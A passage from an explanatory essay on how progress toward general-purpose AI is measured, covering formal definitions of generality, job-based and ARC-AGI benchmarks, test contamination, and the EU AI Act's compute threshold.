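The October 2026 results offer some evidence for a general skill. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the same maths problems plus 5,000 programming problems, for the same number of steps. It beat the copy trained on maths alone on 15 of the 18 tests, and only three of those 15 were programming tests. It scored 46% on the maths contest, compared with 33% for the maths-only copy. The comparison appears to rest on one training run of each kind, so chance could explain part of the difference. Like the maths-only copy, the copy trained on both was worse than the original model at using tools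 and following instructions.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested this more directly by trying their six-subject models on two benchmarks outside those subjects. The smaller model did no better than rivals with narrower training. The larger one tied with its best rival on following instructions and scored 34% on a broad mixture of tasks, against 29% for the best rival. This could mean that bigger models get more general benefit from varied training, but two benchmarks are too few to establish it. Hu and colleagues found the reverse in the models they compared, where the larger ones gained mainly in the subjects they were trained on.

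On this evidence, training carries over between tasks that require careful reasoning and have answers a program can check, while tool use, instruction-following and unfamiliar kinds of puzzle mostly need their own training. The evidence comes only from models with at most 32 billion parameters and covers only a handful of subjects. The leading laboratories train much larger models on far more tasks, and variety could have a greater effect at that scale. None of these studies increased the number of training tasks in steps, from ten to a hundred to a thousand, while testing on the same held-out tasks.

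## How should progress toward general-purpose AI be judged?

To decide whether AI has become more general, people need to agree on what generality is and how to measure it. Researchers have proposed several measures since 2007. Some are based on what a system can already do and others on how efficiently it learns something new, so the same system can look general by one measure and narrow by another.

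### An average over every environment

Shane Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they turned it into a formula:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

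Suppose there are only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that performs perfectly in the simplest environment and gets nothing in the others scores 0.5. An agent that performs perfectly in only the other two scores 0.375, even though it succeeds in more environments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language chosen. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that any agent a computer could run can score near the top or the bottom of the range, depending on that choice. The formula defines what a perfectly general agent would be good at, but it doesn't help compare two chatbots.

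### Range and level

*I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) illustrates another weakness of averages with two systems and five tasks. One system scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task. The other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8, but the first seems more general.

Simply measuring how uneven the scores are would not work, because any system does worse on harder tasks. Hernández-Orallo therefore treats a system as perfectly general if it succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and at nothing beyond it. He plots the system's success rate against difficulty and calculates two numbers:

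capability = area under the curve

generality = 1 / √(2m − capability²)

Here m is the area under a second curve, which shows difficulty multiplied by success rate. The square root, which he calls the spread, is 0 if success stops at a sharp line, and grows as successes and failures mix. Four invented systems show how this works:

| What the system can do | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
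| Every task up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Every task up to 4, and half of those from 4 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Every task up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 0 | Infinite |

The first three systems are equally capable but differ greatly in generality. The last is twice as capable as the first and exactly as general. A program that could do only the very easiest tasks, but all of them, would also be perfectly general, so a generality score means little without a capability score.

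The result depends on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo allows difficulty to be based on either the tasks themselves, such as the resources needed to solve them, or how a population performs. If the population is people, a model that solves olympiad problems but can't read a clock has a large spread, because it passes a very hard task and fails an easy one. If the population is other models, reading a clock may count as hard, and the same model looks much more general. Someone who wants to know whether a model can replace a person should use human difficulty.

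In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers measure how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of asking how intelligent it is. They point out that this requires no belief in a hidden quality called intelligence or in a fixed list of important tasks. They first define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. Later they argue that an average is not enough, for much the same reason as Hernández-Orallo, and add a measure of spread based on his.

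Their version of the spread is flawed because it grows whenever a system learns to do harder tasks. It measures how far the system's successes lie from the average difficulty of those successes. By their formula, the system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a generality of 0.31, while the one that solves everything up to 10 has only 0.11. Even the system that solves half of the tasks up to 10 scores higher than that, at 0.15. Hernández-Orallo's formula avoids this problem by subtracting the capability.

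The proposal to measure breadth and reliability is still sensible, but it leaves open which tasks to include and how much each should count. Raji and colleagues had objected that nobody has a list of everything people do to draw a fair sample from, and Dhar and colleagues don't provide one.

### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper that Legg helped to write, rates a system's depth and breadth separately. On depth, a "competent" system does at least as well as 50% of skilled adults, an "expert" one as well as 90%, and a "virtuoso" as well as 99%. "Emerging" is below these levels, at about the level of an unskilled person, and "superhuman" is above them. Breadth is either narrow or general. The paper rated AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging.

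This scheme is easy to understand, and it stops people from mistaking AlphaGo's skill at Go for general ability. But a general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, which the paper doesn't list, and "most" allows for large gaps. If there were 100 tasks, a system that beats 95% of skilled adults on 55 of them and fails at the other 45 could count as an expert. One that beats 85% of skilled adults on all 100 would only be competent, although most employers would find it easier to use.

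Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to supply the missing list in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They take their ten categories from a theory of human abilities that builds on John Carroll's work on mental tests. The categories include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory storage, vision and speed, and each is worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, but neither got any points for long-term memory storage.

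The profile is more informative than the total. A system with full marks in nine categories and no long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would forget each day's work by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point themselves. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give that system 0%, which seems too harsh for a system that could do much useful work. Neither calculation measures how much a missing ability matters, because that depends on the job.

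The list also comes from research on how people differ, which can leave out abilities that everyone has, as Davis warned about examinations. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this by including basic skills, such as remembering an earlier conversation, but a profile based on human abilities may still miss weaknesses that only machines have.

### Tests on paid work

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by results, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is close to the employment test that Nilsson proposed in 2005. It doesn't depend on any assumption about what intelligence is, and it includes tasks based on whether someone pays for them.

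An AI system's results depend heavily on which jobs the test includes. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's work as good or better about 48% of the time. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, made up of 240 freelance projects such as designing a building or making a short animation. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since then.

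GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while the freelance projects are longer and often need several kinds of software. A large part of many jobs is working out what the client wants, which is hard to include in either test.

Reliability matters more at work than in most benchmarks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test on real spreadsheets and reports in which GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This standard is strict, since a model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, would score only about 59%.

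OpenAI gave no GDPval result when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that this left open whether the model met the company's own definition. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points on a new, internal version of GDPval. That comparison shows progress between models, but not how either model compares with people.

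A good result on paid work also wouldn't prove that any one system is general. A company could achieve it with hundreds of narrow systems, each built for one occupation. Nilsson's test rules this out by requiring a single system.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that all such lists of tasks miss the point. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns. In simplified form, averaged over many tasks:

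intelligence = difficulty of the new tasks learned / (built-in knowledge + practice)

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, so Chollet designed a test that tries to hold the bottom of the fraction fixed. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to move every object as if gravity pulled it down. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, and each has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind.

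The third version consists of games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which the ARC Prize Foundation published, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player's score on each level is

(actions a good human player needed / actions the AI needed)²

up to a limit slightly above human performance. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matched the human on the first three and then got stuck would score 40%. One that finished all five but took twice as many actions would score only 25%. The score is therefore not the share of games a system can finish.

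The foundation's claim that humans can solve all the games applies to people as a group. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation could accept a game if at least two finished it. A typical person would presumably fail some games and score well below 100%.

### How the ARC scores rose

AI systems scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 for its first five years, until 2024. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, every approach did much worse on it than on the first version. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) interpreted the drop between versions as a sign of fundamental limits in combining known rules in new ways. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so any limits the earlier models had were not limits of AI in general.

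ARC-AGI-3 followed the same course faster. When it launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A system would have scored nearly 7% by finishing only the first, deliberately easy level of every game as efficiently as a person. The best models still scored below 1% in May. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some of the failures. Claude Opus 4.7 identified that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but did not infer that it had to aim the bucket before pouring. GPT-5.5 misidentified a key-matching game as the arcade game *Breakout*.

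| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI itself measured the 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

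The two setups differ in what the model retains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so they still fit. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

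Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the model's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation, and calls the adapted setup inaccessible to rival developers. But human players also remember their own reasoning, so letting a model do so is not a trick for solving puzzles. In his response to the GPT-5.6 Sol result, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly rejected setups that contain knowledge of the test but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the developer reports them. Although the standard setup is better for comparing companies on equal terms, the adapted one gives better evidence of what the model can do.

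### What a rise shows once developers aim at the test

Chollet's measure works only if the tasks are new to the system, which is hard to guarantee once a test is famous. Developers can have a model write thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The puzzles in the real test may then contain little that is new to the system, even if none of them appeared in training.

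*ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that something like this happened with the first two versions. Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention colours or the name of the benchmark. The model had evidently learned about ARC-AGI in training. This doesn't show how much of its score came from that knowledge, or whether Google had deliberately trained it on the puzzles.

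Practice of this kind can give even a very narrow system a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained only on ARC data and couldn't write a sentence. It solved 76% of the public test puzzles, and training it and producing its answers took about four hours on a single chip. It scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest on the second version with 91.25%, using a system that runs without an internet connection. The winner of the separate contest on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup, though the contest used a different set of games. Entrants build their systems for these contests, so their scores are weak evidence of wider ability.

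Claude Opus 5 is a harder case because it is a general-purpose model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. ARC Prize credited its score to better reasoning. But Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but one private test can't establish that.

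Several things suggest that practice doesn't explain everything. The official scores come from secret games, which the foundation made harder than the public ones and deliberately different. At about the same time, OpenAI's models were also solving previously unsolved maths problems and old ciphers, which practice on coloured grids can't explain. Practice on games may also build some general skill, as it seemed to in the GlyphBench experiment.

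The ARC scores therefore show that current models can discover the rules of a small, unfamiliar world and act on them efficiently. They don't show how well a model would learn a task whose whole format was new to it. The best evidence for that is how models perform when a new test first appears, before any developer can prepare for it. In March 2026, they performed very badly on such a test. Another new test would show whether GPT-6.2 Astra does better.

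The series also can't show how much the gap between AI and human learning has shrunk, because the test changes each time. ARC Prize says it wants to measure the remaining gap, and it designs a harder version whenever models catch up. Each version shows only that its designers could still find something people do better. ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score would not prove that a system has general intelligence, since its games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

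### Generality in European law

Lawmakers in the European Union needed to define generality to decide which companies have extra duties. The AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of such models must, among other things, document how they trained them and publish a summary of the training material.

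The Act doesn't define how much generality is significant. Its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the way language models are, should qualify. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said it could not give a precise list of tasks a model must be able to do, so it chose a rule of thumb based on the amount of computing used in training. Under this rule, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video.

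A common estimate for language models is

operations = 6 × parameters × words or word pieces in the training text

A model with 7 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 2.4 trillion word pieces, which is a modest amount by current standards.

The rule measures how much computing went into a model rather than the range of tasks it can do, so it would be a poor guide on its own. A company could use 10^24 operations to train a program that only transcribes speech. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or simulating the weather, is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it. Someone therefore still has to judge what the model can do.

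A threshold based on the number of computing operations is reasonable for a law, because a developer can count the operations before releasing a model and can't lower the count by making the model do badly on a test. But the count is a poor measure of progress, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Models below the threshold will therefore become more general while their count stays the same.

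### Is generality the wrong goal?

Some critics think people shouldn't try to measure progress toward generality, because it isn't worth pursuing for its own sake. When people explain why they want a general system, they usually name particular abilities, such as proving theorems, doing research or adapting to a new job. If separate narrow systems could do all of these things and nobody would miss anything, then "generality" was only a short name for those abilities. Narrow systems are also often cheaper to run, and easier to test because they do less.

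Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence as the field's guiding goal. People who use the term disagree about what it means, and a vague goal hides choices about which problems matter and whom the technology should serve. A company that promises a general-purpose system can also put off deciding which uses to design it for.

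Nobody can list every task in advance. Carter Church had no codebreaking system for Napoleonic letters, and no company would have built one for a single letter. He could use GPT-6 Astra because it was not limited to tasks someone had foreseen. Adaptability is itself an ability, as the critics say, but a collection of narrow systems lacks it.

Cost does not clearly favour narrow systems either. Each one may be cheap to run, but someone has to build it. Newell's estimate for trigonometry and the years that doctors spent on Watson show how much work a second task can take. A user can often just describe the task to a general-purpose model. A narrow system is probably still the better choice for a job that comes up millions of times in the same form, such as reading postcodes.

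The "no free lunch" theorem does not rule out general ability, though critics sometimes cite it as if it did. Under the theorem, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. But most possible problems are pure noise, with no pattern to learn, and the average gives them the same weight as the problems people care about. A more realistic worry is that a system with limited resources must specialise. Hernández-Orallo suggests that limited resources can instead favour doing all the easy tasks over doing a few hard ones. For example, an animal that can handle two simple situations will usually do better than one that can handle a single difficult situation.

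The value of generality depends on how often new tasks come up. One system might have 1,000 separate skills, while another has 100 that also help it with slightly unfamiliar tasks. A tax office that does the same work every year should choose the first, but a research laboratory would probably choose the second. The critics are right that companies seldom say which new tasks they have in mind.

None of these replies addresses the worry about safety, which is that a system that can do unforeseen tasks can also do harm that nobody tested for. That is a reason to test general-purpose models more thoroughly and to limit what people let them do, whatever their benefits.

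### Questions for an announced success

None of these measures is enough by itself to show whether a new result is progress toward general-purpose AI. Someone who reads that an AI system has mastered a task can learn more by asking a few questions about it.

If developers built a system for a particular task, as with Deep Blue, we can infer very little from its success about how it would do on other tasks. The same is true if they built the software around a model for the task. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to write such software for three of its public games and then tried it on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the extra software and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game but was useless in the second.

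Outsiders can seldom find out whether a model's training material contained items similar to those on a test, and developers may not know either. The best substitute is either a task whose answer did not exist when the model was trained, such as an unsolved problem, or a private test that differs from the public ones. Opus 5's weaker results on Witness show what such a check can reveal.

A single success means much less if it was selected from many attempts. Suppose a narrow system has a 5% chance of succeeding at any task nobody prepared it for. If its developers try it on 40 such tasks and announce only the successes, they have an 87% chance of at least one success to announce. An observer who initially gave the system a 20% chance of being general, as in the calculation with captions, should then raise that estimate only to about 22%. The same success in a single attempt would have raised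 it to 80%. Developers should therefore report how many tasks they tried and how they chose them.

Progress should also be judged by what a system fails at, because only failures show where an ability stops. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup, solves extremely hard problems but often has trouble working out what its user wanted. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus says that people who drew sweeping conclusions from an Astra model's success committed the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that whatever is true of a part is true of the whole. A list of failures makes that mistake less likely. It is most useful if the developers chose the tasks before they knew the results, and if it includes some tasks that any adult could do.
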